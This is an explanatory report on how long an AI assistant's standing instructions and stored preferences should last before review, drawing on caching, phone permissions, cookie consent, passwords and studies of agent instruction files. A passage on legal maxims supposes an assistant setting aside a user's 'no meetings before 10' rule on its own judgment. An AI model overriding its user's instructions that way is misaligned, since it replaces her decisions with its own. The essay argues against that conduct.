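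A false alarm does more damage if the software deletes rules without asking. In *Invalidation Contracts for Cross-Episode Agent Memory*, Wu (2026) tested agents that store fixes for rejected requests to a payments service and reuse them later. The service gives its tables of reference data version numbers, so an agent can tell when a table has changed. In one test, a table's version number changed but the agent's stored fix was still correct. On four of the seven models, discarding everything learned from that table reduced first-attempt success on the affected requests from two-thirds to zero. Success returned to two-thirds when the agent discarded only entries whose own row had changed. Each run included only three such requests, but the problem is clear enough. An assistant that responded to a divorce by deleting everything it had stored about the family would also delete the note that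 the children need car seats.

Wu sees no value in expiry by age when the server sends version numbers with every response. This agrees with the formula, in which the best interval grows without limit as *m* approaches zero. But the service controls the tables and changes a version number whenever their contents change, while an assistant gets no such signal when a child starts taking the bus.

### Timers and change notices in computing

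Computer scientists have worked on this choice for decades in designing caches, which store local copies of data so that a program doesn't have to fetch the original each time. The usual way to keep a copy reasonably current is to give it a time-to-live, a timer that starts when the copy arrives. When the timer runs out, the cache discards the copy or fetches a new one. The alternative is invalidation, in which the system holding the original sends a message when the data changes.

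*Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications* (Mao, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) compares timers with change notices mathematically and in simulations, some based on traffic from Meta and Twitter. Timers use a lot of resources when data must be very fresh, because halving the time-to-live roughly doubles the number of fetches, whether or not anything has changed. Change notices use none while the data stays the same. In one worked example with nine reads for every write, a timer used about five to ten times the resources that change notices did, assuming that a notice takes no more resources than a fetch. The advantage can disappear when data changes often but is rarely read.

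Timers have the important advantage of running out even if a change notice goes missing. Without a timer, the cache may keep an outdated copy indefinitely. An assistant that relied only on events would have the same weakness. It might miss the email from the new school and never get another sign that the old rule has lapsed.

An assistant could let a rule's review date pass and ask about the rule at the next relevant request, since a lapsed rule does no harm while it goes unused. Some caches similarly discard a copy when its timer runs out and wait until somebody needs the data before fetching it again, which avoids fetching data that nobody wants. For "no meetings before 10", the assistant would ask when the next nine o'clock invitation arrived. The woman would then have a real meeting to consider, which may make her think harder than an annual form would.

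*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) combines a time limit with notice of changes. A computer that copies a file from a server also receives a lease, say for 10 seconds, during which it can use the copy without checking whether the file has changed. Before changing the file, the server must ask every leaseholder for approval, and each one that agrees marks its copy as invalid. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to run out, so the change is delayed by at most the term of the lease.

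Short leases gave nearly all the benefit of long ones. For one client that reads a file *R* times a second, a lease of *t* seconds reduces the number of checks to about 1/(1 + *Rt*) of the number without a lease. The measured value of *R* was 0.864, so a 10-second lease removed about 90 per cent of the checks. The server's total load was then only 4.5 per cent above its load with a lease that never expired. Questions to a user follow a similar pattern. Asking yearly instead of monthly saves 11 questions a year, and asking every ten years instead of yearly saves less than one.

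But leases guarantee a correct copy only because the server delays the change, and an assistant can't delay a change such as a child leaving school. The internet's domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, is a closer match. It gives each answer a time-to-live but doesn't promise that the answer will stay correct for that long. Gray and Cheriton also describe the Andrew file system, whose server sent a notice when a file changed. Each client also checked with the server every ten minutes in case a connection had failed. Andrew therefore relied mainly on events and used the clock to limit how long a client could use an outdated file after missing a notice.

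### How often should an agent reconsider its own plans?

An agent can also spend too much of its own time checking. *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent moves towards targets that appear and disappear. A "bold" agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a "cautious" one reconsidered at every opportunity.

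Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better, because they could abandon a target that had disappeared or switch to a new one. The interval formula is consistent with these results, since a higher λ shortens the best interval and a higher *c* lengthens it.

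The analogy with a standing instruction is only partial. A Tileworld agent spends its own time reconsidering and can see whether the target is still there, whereas an assistant asking about a rule spends the user's time and often can't see the relevant change. Still, the experiment suggests that an assistant shouldn't reconsider every instruction at the same fixed rate. It might reasonably ask a user who has just started a new job about her working hours after a month, but wait two years to ask someone whose routine is settled.

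### Where the formulas fail

#### A hazard that changes with age

If λ changes slowly, the designer can recalculate the interval at each question, as in the maintenance model. A Weibull curve can represent this change. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one, taken from earlier work, to decide which ageing memories to remove or archive. In its standard form, the curve gives the chance of survival to time *t* as e^(−(*t*/η)^κ), where η sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ = 1, falls with age if κ is smaller and rises if κ is larger. However, the framework's clock restarts whenever the system retrieves the memory, so a rule in regular use never ages, as with Copilot's 28-day limit.

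Web caches sometimes use a common rule of thumb based on a falling hazard. They treat a page as fresh for a tenth of the time since it was last modified (Public Object, 2015), so a page that has gone 100 days without a change counts as fresh for another 10. If the hazard really is inversely proportional to age, the interval formula is more cautious, because *T* grows only with the square root of age. An instruction that has lasted four times as long as another should get an interval twice as long, whereas the caching rule would make it four times as long.

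The web's rule also depends on somebody updating the page when its content changes. People maintain standing instructions less carefully. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) followed 247,694 instructions in files such as CLAUDE.md and found that maintainers became less likely to delete an instruction as it aged, which he attributes to their forgetting why it was there. A designer who estimated λ from such deletions would probably set it too low for old rules. A rule's age should be measured by how long the user has confirmed it, not by how long it has gone unedited.

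Some instructions are especially likely to become outdated at a known time. Models of how search engines should schedule return visits to web pages usually assume that pages change at a constant average rate. *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, by Cho and Garcia-Molina, tested policies for refreshing copies on data from 270 sites over more than four months. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance* notes that such data supported the constant-rate assumption within its limits, but that another study found most changes happening during US working hours. Changes to school routines are even less evenly spread. If the assistant checked the 10 o'clock rule every July, it would learn that the school run had ended almost immediately, but if it checked every January, it would keep declining meetings for about six months after the school run ended.

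#### Rules that lapse together

Suppose 20 rules all depend on the user's job, each wastes 8 minutes a year once it is out of date, and λ is still 0.25. With a separate yearly question for each rule, the total time lost would be 40 minutes a year. A single question, "do you still work at the bank?", could cover all 20. The group's combined *L* is 160 minutes, so the best interval between questions is about 12 weeks, and the total time lost falls to 9 minutes a year.

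If the assistant has to ask about each rule separately, it should spread the questions out. If it asks about all 20 on the same day each year, the rules stay in force for an average of six months after the user leaves the bank. If it asks about one every 18 days, the first question after the user leaves comes within about nine days on average. If the user answers "no", the assistant should then check the other 19.

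Both methods require a record of which rules depend on the job, such as the links between memories in *PACMI*. Caches also benefit from grouping. Gray and Cheriton suggest one lease per directory for standard system files, which programs read constantly and administrators seldom change. The server renews all these leases by periodic broadcast, and when a file needs to change, it leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast. Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, in *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, found that grouping data into volumes could cut server messages by 40 per cent compared with a standard method.

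A team could do the same with its agents' instructions by reissuing the list of current rules each month and letting any rule left off it lapse. This would work only if someone reviewed the list before each reissue.

#### Users who approve without reading

So far, the calculations assume that every question reveals a lapsed rule. Let *v* be the probability that it does, because the user reads it and answers correctly. A lapsed rule then stays in force for *T*(2 − *v*)/(2*v*) on average instead of *T*/2, and the best interval becomes

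*T* = √(2*cv*/((2 − *v*)λ*L*))

If users think about only half of the questions, *v* = 0.5 and the interval shrinks from a year to seven months. The total time lost rises from 2 to about 3.5 minutes a year.

Following this advice could make things worse. If frequent questions train people to press "keep", as experience with permission prompts and password expiry suggests, *v* falls again and, under the formula, the assistant should ask even more often. A designer who sees nearly every question answered with "keep" in under a second should treat those answers as weak evidence and change the question. "Should I accept this nine o'clock meeting?" is harder to answer without thinking than "Keep your 12 saved preferences?"

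### Which rules suit which trigger?

A single timer would work badly for most of these rules. *Fortunate Recall* criticises an earlier memory system, MemoryBank, for using a single forgetting curve, and faults Mem0 for having no expiry tied to the date of an event. The table applies the formulas to several kinds of rule, using rough guesses of λ and *L*, so the intervals are judgements.

| Kind of rule | Use of the calendar | Events that should prompt a review |
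|---|---|---|
| A rule with a known end, such as "until school finishes in July" | End or review it on that date | An earlier change of school |
| Rules that depend on a job or address | One question for the whole group, every few months to two years depending on the stakes | A new employer, a move |
| Tastes in food, music or style | An occasional question, at most yearly | Repeated choices that go against the stored taste |
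| Prohibitions and filters | A review date, with the question at the next item the rule would block | Any change that removes the reason for the rule |
| Permission to spend money or act for the user | A short term, with silent lapse if nobody renews it | A change of role, supplier or account |
| Allergies and other safety rules | An occasional question, with no silent lapse | A new diagnosis or test result |
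| Moods and needs for one trip | Don't store them beyond the occasion | None |

Expiry should follow an event when the software can find evidence that a rule no longer applies, such as emails from a new employer. A change of taste may leave no evidence, so stored tastes mostly have to expire by date. Bad timing does little harm here, because a wrong song wastes only a few minutes.

Most other rules need both a timer and a way to detect relevant events. With only a timer, the assistant obeys a lapsed rule for half the review interval on average, and can shorten that time only by asking more often. If it relies on detection alone, a change it misses can leave the rule in force for years. For "no meetings before 10", the assistant could set a review for July, ask sooner if the woman mentions the bus, and otherwise wait to ask until the first nine o'clock invitation of the new school year.

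## What has automatic expiry of permissions, consent and passwords shown?

When a user lets a phone app use the camera or their location, the permission usually covers later occasions too, much like a standing instruction. People often forget what they have allowed. Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, logged the permissions on 132 Android users' phones for two weeks and quizzed the owners, who had about 99 apps each. When an app had a permission, the owners correctly said so 49 per cent of the time, wrongly said it didn't 21 per cent of the time, and otherwise didn't know. Phone and browser makers have responded by making some old permissions lapse and asking users about others.

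### Permissions that lapse through disuse

Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has withdrawn sensitive permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for a few months (at least three, according to 9to5Google). The user gets a message and can allow access again when next using the app. Android Central reports that Google chose this over extra prompts, and describes the permissions as too numerous for anyone to track.

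In *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices*, Visontay and Jiang (2021) announced that Google would extend auto-reset to phones running Android 6 to 10. It is on by default only for apps built for Android 11 or later. For older apps, users have to turn it on themselves, so an app its developer abandoned years ago may keep its permissions indefinitely.

In May 2021, N-Marandi reported in *What's new in Android Privacy* that Android had reset permissions for 8.5 million apps in 14 days. That figure doesn't show how often the resets were right. A better test would be how many of those permissions users later restored.

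The rule makes sense because people usually get no benefit from sharing their location with an app they don't open. But some apps work in the background, and their developers can ask the user to turn the reset off. Android also exempts permissions that an employer has fixed by policy.

Similarly, the Safety Check in Google's Chrome browser withdraws permissions such as location or microphone access from sites the user hasn't visited in a long time, according to Google's *New performance and safety features are coming to Chrome*. It runs automatically and tells the user what it has withdrawn, as Kamau explains in *New safety features in Chrome for more protection*. Google later extended this to sites' permission to send notifications. *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* justifies the change by reporting that users interact with fewer than 1 per cent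 of notifications. This suggests that many notifications are unwanted, but users may read a useful one, such as a storm warning, without clicking on it.

The reasons people give for withdrawing permissions manually support using disuse as a signal for expiry. Prange and colleagues asked about 682 withdrawals, and the most common reason, given for about half, was that the user didn't need the feature. Privacy came second, at 31 per cent. But some of these withdrawals affected apps that people used heavily, such as TikTok, which doesn't need the camera to play videos. Android's timer would miss these because it tracks whether the user opens the app, not whether the app needs each permission.

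Participants also tended to change several permissions at once, about four per app on average. A user who has just corrected one of an assistant's stored rules might likewise be willing to look at a few more.

### Reminders on the iPhone

Apple reminds users about location access instead of withdrawing it. Since iOS 13, released in 2019, iPhones have periodically shown users a map of where an app has tracked them in the background. Users can then keep "always allow" or limit the app to times when it is in use, according to MacRumors' *Apple Responds to Report on iOS 13's Frequent Location Tracking Reminders* (2019). The permission continues unless they choose the limit. Developer documentation from Zendrive, whose software collects location data inside other companies' apps, says the iPhone occasionally asks again after a user chooses "always", but does not ask again after they choose "only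 while using".

Background location data from iPhones fell by 68 per cent after iOS 13 came out, according to figures from the marketing data firm Location Sciences, reported in MacRumors' *New Figures Suggest Apple's Location Privacy Controls in iOS 13 Are Working* (2020). iOS 13's reminders about background tracking probably account for only part of that fall. Apple had also removed "always allow" from the first request an app makes, so fewer people would have chosen it. Data collected while apps were open, which the reminders didn't cover, also fell, by 24 per cent.

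Many users had never really decided to grant the earlier permissions. An advertising executive told Digiday that the share of users who agreed to background tracking was often below 50 per cent, down from nearly 100 per cent three years earlier, when people didn't know they had a choice. Users haven't chosen the preferences an assistant infers either, so if they reject many when first asked, some may have been wrong from the start.

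MacRumors also relays complaints that the reminders came back every few days even after users had repeatedly chosen "always allow". In *Location access for iOS app*, a thread on a home-automation forum, a man says he restored background access on his wife's phone about ten times, but it switched back each time. She told him she wasn't doing anything, but when he asked specifically about the prompt, she said she had seen it and always chose "while using".

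This is habituation, in which people answer a familiar prompt by routine instead of considering it. The thread is a single anecdote, but it shows that a habitual answer can end a permission the household wants, as well as preserve an outdated one. Prange and colleagues warn that recurring reminders can overburden users. They also cite a study of 1,719 Android users, who were more likely to refuse a request they didn't expect and less likely to refuse one that came with an explanation. So a designer can change users' answers by changing when and how the software requests permission.

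### How long does consent to cookies last?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time but sets no fixed lifetime for that consent. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, recommends renewing consent at appropriate intervals. It also says that consent stops being valid after a particular event, a considerable change in how the data is used.

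The French regulator, CNIL, suggests that websites wait six months before asking users again for consent to cookies, the small files that sites store in a browser, often to track people. Its draft advice called this period suitable, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CNIL Publishes Draft Recommendations on How to Get Users’ Consent for Cookies*, and the final version calls it best practice, according to Osborne Clarke's *French data protection authority adopts final guidelines on cookies*. Sites should remember the user's choice for that long and not ask at every visit, although JD Supra notes that the period can vary with the type of cookie.

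A website that makes money from tracking has more reason to ask users for consent again after they refuse than after they agree. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making sites wait at least six months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. After that, a site could ask again, but it still couldn't treat the refusal as consent. The law firm Osborne Clarke finds the rule convincing but expects disputes over what counts as "the same purpose" on a site with several functions.

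The proposal is not yet law, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. A compromise text in the Council kept the six-month rule but dropped a provision that would have let browsers send the user's choice to every site automatically, according to PPC Land. Parliament had still not published a position on those signals in late June 2026, according to GDPRLocal's *Cookie Banner Reform Where the EU Digital Omnibus Debate Stands*. The AI half of the same package reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). The campaign group EDRi (2026) accepts longer-lasting refusals as a legitimate aim but wants the rules to stay in the separate law on electronic privacy.

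Even if every site followed the six-month rule, someone who regularly visits 100 sites and refuses consent on each could see 200 banners a year. With a browser signal, they could make the choice once.

People's answers to consent banners can also be far from what they want. GDPRLocal cites research by noyb, a privacy group that campaigns against tracking, suggesting that 3 to 10 per cent of users want to be tracked, while as many as 90 per cent click "accept" on banners designed to encourage it. The gap reflects the design of the banners as well as habit. An AI company that asked users every few months whether to keep their stored preferences would have a similar conflict of interest if it earned more by keeping them.

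### Why forced password changes failed

By 2010, administrators had been making people change their passwords on a schedule for over 25 years. When the practice began, cracking a password could take months, so a scheduled change might come before the attacker finished. It could also lock out an attacker who had got in unnoticed, unless they could guess the new password from the old one.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested that condition on old accounts at the University of North Carolina, which required a new password every three months. They took one password from each account and tried to guess a later one by making small edits, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" or "dance#7" to "dance#78". They used data from other accounts to decide which edits their program should try first. With sequences of up to three edits, the program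 found the later password in 41 per cent of accounts, in under three seconds of computing on average. With a smaller set of edits, it broke 17 per cent of accounts in fewer than five guesses on average, few enough to try on a login page.

The 41 per cent is a share of the 7,752 accounts, out of 10,374 in the full dataset, for which the researchers had already cracked a suitable password by other means. If the method had failed on all the others, it would still have worked on about 31 per cent of the total.

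Choosing strong passwords didn't reliably protect people either. Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by estimated password strength and broke 54 per cent of the weakest fifth, 22 per cent of the next fifth and 40 per cent of the strongest. They suggest that people who worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another, but say this needs more testing. They also repeat an anecdote about a user who changed his password repeatedly until his favourite dropped off the list of recent ones, then went back to it.

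*Revisiting Password Rules* (Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot, 2016) reviewed later research that also questioned the advice to change passwords often. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose guidance many organisations follow, now says that organisations must not require periodic changes, but must force a change when there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

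People had to invent and memorise a new password on a schedule even when, as far as they could tell, nothing was wrong with the old one, and many did as little as the rule allowed. If an assistant deleted all of a user's preferences every January and asked her to write them out again, she would probably paste in last year's list. "No meetings before 10" would then have a new date even though she hadn't reconsidered it.

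### Website certificates and cheap renewal

Website certificates are expiring more often. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a web address, and browsers check it before opening a secure connection. The statement can become outdated if the address changes hands or somebody steals the key. In April 2025, the browser makers and certificate issuers that set the rules voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

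A 47-day limit means about eight renewals a year for each certificate, which would be tedious by hand. But software can automatically request the new certificate, prove that the site controls the address and install the result. The interval formula justifies renewing 8.5 times as often if each renewal takes about a seventieth of the effort, which automation can plausibly achieve.

Automatic renewal is useful here because the issuer has to confirm, at renewal or recently enough beforehand, that the applicant controls the web address. A scheduled password change doesn't check whether a thief has the old password. An assistant could check the user's current work calendar before renewing "my office is in Leeds". If it extended every stored preference on its expiry date without checking, the date would have no effect.

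Expiry has worked best where renewal takes little effort, as with certificates, or where disuse is good evidence that nobody needs the permission, as with forgotten apps. It failed with passwords because people had to create and memorize a new one each time. Cookie banners and location reminders are mixed cases because each is easy to answer, but people who see hundreds of them learn not to read them.

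### Lapsed permissions and lapsed preferences

If Android wrongly withdraws a permission, the user usually finds out quickly. They open the app to take a picture, the app asks for camera access, and they restore it with one tap. If an assistant wrongly drops the instruction "no meetings before 10", nothing prompts it to ask the user before it accepts a 9 o'clock invitation.

Expiry also affects permissions and prohibitions differently. Software can do less after a permission expires, so a mistaken expiry is mostly an inconvenience, but an assistant can do more after a prohibition expires. A user who has told an assistant never to give her address to a former partner would not want that rule to lapse because he hadn't asked for the address in three months.

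Disuse is also harder to interpret for preferences, because the assistant can reset the timer by applying a rule itself, as with Copilot. Android's approach better suits permissions that people give an assistant. Authority to pay a supplier, for example, could lapse after three months without an invoice.

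## Does recording the reason for an instruction show when it has lapsed?

Disuse can't show that "no meetings before 10" has lapsed, but the woman's reason for the rule might. Suppose she had typed "no meetings before 10, because of the school run". With that rationale, or recorded reason, someone could check whether the school run still happens, which they wouldn't know to do from the rule alone.

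An assistant that knows the reason for the rule could check a school calendar or notice an email about a bus pass. It could also ask "Do you still take your daughter to school?", which the woman can easily answer, instead of "Keep this rule?", to which she might say yes out of habit. The reason also suggests when the rule might not apply. There is no school run in August, so the assistant might ask whether she would accept early meetings during the holidays.

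### When the reason for a law ceases

An old legal maxim, *cessante ratione legis, cessat ipsa lex*, holds that a law lapses once its purpose has gone. *Perry v. Inhabitants of Town of Lincolnville*, a Maine case from 1950, quotes it from the English judge Edward Coke. Under an old rule, taxpayers had to bring their lists of property to the assessors in person. This made sense when many communities had no mail service and an assessor with a question could reach a distant taxpayer only over poor roads, but by 1950 that reason no longer applied.

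*Flores-Haro v. Slade* (2016), a decision of the United States District Court in Oregon, illustrates the maxim with a reduced speed limit near a school that later closes. But a driver would be unwise to speed past the empty building on the strength of a Latin maxim. Courts apply it after hearing arguments, and they don't treat it as a licence to ignore legislation. California's Civil Code includes a version, "When the reason of a rule ceases, so should the rule itself", in a list reproduced in Adams Stirling's *Maxims of Jurisprudence*. The Code adds that its maxims are there to help people apply its other provisions justly, and do not qualify them. An assistant is closer to the driver than to the court, because it follows rules that somebody else made. (For private agreements, the nearest doctrine is frustration of purpose.)

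A rule can also outlast its original reason. Under the common law, marriage revoked a woman's existing will, because a wife could no longer change it and a will has to be changeable. Maine's legislature then gave married women the power to make, alter and revoke wills, and in 1889 the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine held that marriage should no longer revoke them. The court noted that England had meanwhile made marriage revoke both men's and women's wills. The old reason had never applied to men, so the English rule must have had a different one.

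The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argues that if people set a rule aside whenever the reason for it doesn't apply, it is no longer a rule, only a rule of thumb. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives the example of a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign. The sign excludes a well-behaved guide dog that would cause no trouble, just as a minimum driving age of 16 excludes some responsible 15-year-olds. If the person applying a rule corrects every such misfit, the decisions are the same as if there were no rule and everyone reasoned from its purpose.

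It is also unclear where correcting an instruction to fit its purpose would stop. Schauer's *Formalism* (1988) describes a ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet. The quiet is meant to please the town's residents, who would love to see a motorcade there for a local Olympic champion. If the ban should be set aside when it doesn't serve quiet, then quiet should be set aside when it doesn't please the residents, and so on without end. An assistant could reason the same way about the rule that keeps the woman free for the school run. She takes her daughter to school partly to spend time with her, and a nine o'clock meeting might win a contract that pays for a family holiday, where they would also be together. If the assistant books the meeting for that reason, it has replaced her rule with its own opinion about her life.

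*The Deceptive Nature of Rules* adds a practical objection. A traffic rule prevents some of the mistakes drivers would make if they decided for themselves what was safe. If drivers may depart from the rule whenever they think its reason doesn't apply, some will judge correctly, but others will make those mistakes.

These are good reasons not to let an assistant drop a rule on its own when it thinks the reason for the rule no longer holds. They are much weaker objections to an assistant that uses the reason to decide when to ask, and keeps declining early meetings until the woman answers. Schauer also writes mostly about single cases where a rule doesn't fit its reason, such as a Thursday when the child is ill at home. A rule can bind on that Thursday and still need review when the child leaves the school.

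Schauer thinks American judges follow a legal rule unless they have a very strong reason to depart from it. Critics object that a judge can't know whether such a reason exists without examining everything, which defeats the point of having the rule. Schauer tentatively answers that a judge can take "a peek" and follow the rule unless something obvious turns up. Similarly, an assistant might glance at the school calendar when a nine o'clock invitation arrives, and start a proper review only if the calendar shows a change.

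### Why instruction files keep growing

People who write instructions for AI agents rarely record their reasons. Chakrabarti studied files such as CLAUDE.md in 1,867 public code repositories on GitHub. He split every saved version into single instructions and followed each one until it disappeared or the history ended, which gave 247,694 lifetimes. Only 0.9 per cent of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that".

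The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, with an average rise of 226 per cent. The median file ended with 39. Maintainers mostly deleted an instruction soon after adding it or not at all. Chakrabarti fits the chance that they delete an instruction at age *a*, counted in saved changes to the file, with the curve

*h*(*a*) = *s*e^(−*ba*)

where *s* is 0.072 and *b* is 0.222. The chance halves about every three changes (ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1). Because it shrinks so fast, the chances at all future changes add up to only about 0.29, and the share of instructions that escape deletion is about e^(−0.29), or three-quarters. Chakrabarti's exact estimate is 74.5 per cent.

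That figure is an extrapolation, and it leaves out bulk deletion, the most common way for an instruction to disappear. In 67.2 per cent of disappearances, somebody had removed at least three-quarters of the file's instructions at once. The files then grew again, slightly faster than before. Bulk deletions also removed rules that people still needed. When maintainers later added an instruction that repeated a former one, 60 per cent of the time they were restoring one lost in a bulk deletion.

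Chakrabarti's explanation is that adding an instruction is much easier than deleting one safely. After an agent makes a mistake, a maintainer can add a line in seconds. To delete the line a year later, the maintainer has to know that the mistake won't return. Testing the file without that line may not settle this, because another line might cover the same requirement. Removing either line would then seem harmless, but removing both would cause the failure. To be sure of finding the shortest file that works, a maintainer might have to test every combination of instructions, which is about 550 billion (2³⁹) for 39 instructions. A maintainer who remembers the reason for an instruction only needs to check whether that reason still applies.

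An ordinary tidy-up would take 39 tests, not 550 billion, because a maintainer could remove one line at a time, test what is left and restore the line if anything breaks. The resulting file would work, though it might not be the shortest possible. The harder problem is that each test has to be long enough to expose rare failures. For example, a test run in June would not show that a line is needed to prevent a mistake in the year-end accounts.

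The falling deletion rate shows that maintainers leave old rules in place, but it doesn't by itself show that the rules remain valid. In Chakrabarti's model, the deletion rate is roughly the share of rules that are no longer needed multiplied by the chance that the maintainer can still tell. A rate of 1 per cent could mean that half the old rules are no longer needed and maintainers recognise one in fifty of those, or that only 1 per cent are no longer needed and maintainers recognise them all.

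Chakrabarti offers other evidence that forgetting is to blame. People delete instructions they wrote themselves 1.33 times as often as other people delete them, which would make sense if authors remember their reasons for longer. But authors may also feel freer to delete their own work. Chakrabarti didn't ask any maintainers what they remembered, so the forgetting remains an inference.

### An experiment with comments

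Programmers have long recorded their reasons in comments, notes that the computer ignores and the next programmer reads. Chakrabarti tested whether comments would also keep instruction files short. He took requests from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. He hid these requirements from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which attempted a task in each round under the current list of instructions. The program then returned vague complaints, for example that the response had the wrong number of sentences.

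Another copy of the model acted as maintainer and could add or delete instructions. Each round had a new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds. In the version with comments, the maintainer noted beside each new instruction which complaint had prompted it, what the hidden requirement might be and what would prove that guess wrong. Later maintainers read the notes, but the model doing the task never saw them.

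The table shows how much longer the final lists were than necessary. The 51-round run is compared with the benchmark's original instructions, and the 15-round run with a slightly shorter version from which Chakrabarti had dropped instructions the model didn't need.

| Run | What the maintainer could read beside each instruction | Excess length |
|---|---|---|
| 51 rounds | Nothing | 211.3% |
| 51 rounds | Generic comments from a fixed pool | 147.9% |
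| 51 rounds | Earlier maintainers' reasons | 1.4% |
| 15 rounds | Nothing | 56.0% |
| 15 rounds | Nothing, though it had to write reasons | 35.9% |
| 15 rounds | Comments from unrelated tasks | −0.2% |
| 15 rounds | Earlier maintainers' reasons | 12.7% |

In the long run, lists with real reasons were about as short as the originals and met 44.0 per cent of requirements, the same as lists without comments. The absolute numbers are small, at 2.2 instructions against 6.6. All the lists met far fewer requirements than the original instructions, which met 85.6 per cent.

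In the shorter run's controls, having to write a reason that nobody would read achieved nearly half of the reduction, perhaps because it discouraged needless additions. Comments from unrelated tasks produced even shorter lists than real reasons did, but those lists met about five percentage points fewer requirements. The irrelevant comments had apparently led maintainers to delete instructions that mattered. An assistant with a wrong reason on file could likewise be too confident in dropping a rule.

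When maintainers wrote free-form comments instead of filling in set fields, 99.4 per cent of the benefit disappeared. That result, like those of the 51-round run, comes from a single run of the experiment.

The hidden requirements never changed in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether comments help maintainers spot rules that have lapsed. The comments helped them remove surplus instructions, but these were duplicates and bad guesses that had never been right. Nobody has yet run the same experiment with rules that start out right and later become wrong.

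Comments helped stronger maintainers more, but didn't solve the problem. Without comments, Claude Opus 5 built lists 572 per cent longer than the originals. With comments, its lists were still 221 per cent longer, although they also met more requirements than the weaker models' lists did.

Chakrabarti also tried the method on 11 real files. One model read each project's history and reconstructed a reason for every instruction. A second model then pruned the files, cutting 17.1 per cent of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0 per cent when it didn't. An agent followed 44.2 per cent of the instructions that the projects' maintainers later kept when the files were pruned with reasons, 37.6 per cent when they were pruned without reasons, and 42.1 per cent when they were unpruned. Most of the difference between the two pruned versions therefore came from the damage done by pruning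 without reasons, and pruning with reasons was only slightly better than leaving the files alone.

### Following a lost reason through the records

One fact may support several rules, and other plans may depend on those rules. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system, described in 1979, tracks such dependencies. The program stores each belief with its justifications and labels it "in" or "out". If a belief loses its last valid justification, the program labels it "out" and re-examines every belief that depended on it. Those with another valid justification stay "in".

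*PACMI* adapts this to AI agents' memory and replaces the two labels with four. An *active* record is current, and a *superseded* one has been overtaken by newer evidence. A record that *needs verification* depends on something that has changed, and a *historical-only* record is kept mainly for questions about the past. The software never deletes the original text.

Suppose the woman's assistant had linked records like these, and she then remarked that her daughter takes the bus.

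| Record | Link | Label after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| She drives her daughter to school | Directly contradicted | Superseded |
| No meetings before 10 | The school run supports it | Needs verification |
| Weekly team call on Mondays at 10.30 | She used the rule to choose the time | Historical only |
| No meetings after 4 on Fridays | None | Active |

A language model compares the remark with each record and determines that the remark replaces the first one. Ordinary code then follows the links from that record and marks the rule about mornings as doubtful, which gives the assistant a reason to ask about it. The Friday rule has almost the same wording but stays active because it doesn't depend on the school run. A system that looked for similar wording could easily have flagged the wrong rule.

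The team call is wrongly labelled as historical. The team still meets at 10.30, whatever the original reason for choosing that time, so the call should at most need verification. *PACMI* always marks a decision as historical when something it relied on becomes doubtful. Its tests couldn't reveal this fault, because in every test case all the records that depended on an outdated fact were also outdated.

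*PACMI* also differs from Doyle's system when an instruction has more than one reason. Suppose the woman had also recorded that she works best in the quiet before 10. If her first reason failed, Doyle's program would leave the rule in force without flagging it, because one justification remains. *PACMI* would mark the rule as needing verification as soon as either reason failed. That seems better for a personal assistant, as long as the label only leads it to ask her whether the rule still applies.

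In a test of 300 questions, an agent using *PACMI* made 3 errors, compared with 29 for the best rival method. Most of the improvement came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes an outdated fact. Without that step, the agent gave wrong answers to 50 of the 100 questions with outdated assumptions. When the researchers instead stopped the agent from following links between rules and the facts they depend on, total errors rose from 3 to 11, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had only six old memories, so the model could usually see the new evidence without following links. The links may matter more in a store with hundreds of entries, but the researchers haven't tested that. They also supplied the links themselves, so the test doesn't show whether software can infer them from a user's remarks.

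### Several reasons, wrong reasons and no reason

People often have more than one reason for a rule and mention only the first that comes to mind. The woman who says "because of the school run" may also dislike early meetings. A rule can also gain new uses. After two years, a colleague abroad may rely on her free mornings to get comments on drafts, and neither of them would think to tell the assistant.

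Given the earlier figures, dropping the rule without asking makes sense only if there is less than a one in ten chance that she still wants it. To justify deleting rules as soon as their stated reasons no longer apply, an assistant would need to know that users still want fewer than a tenth of those rules. None of these studies measures that share.

When the user gives no reason for an instruction, a model may supply one that is plausible but wrong. Chakrabarti reproduces a comment in which a maintainer justifies the instruction "Do not truncate or cut off your response" by noting that a response had stopped mid-word and suggesting that the model may have hit a length limit. But the experiment's software shortened responses before showing them to the maintainer, so the model had probably finished its answer. A later maintainer who checked this reason would keep seeing shortened responses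 and conclude that the instruction was still needed, so a useless instruction could stay in place indefinitely.

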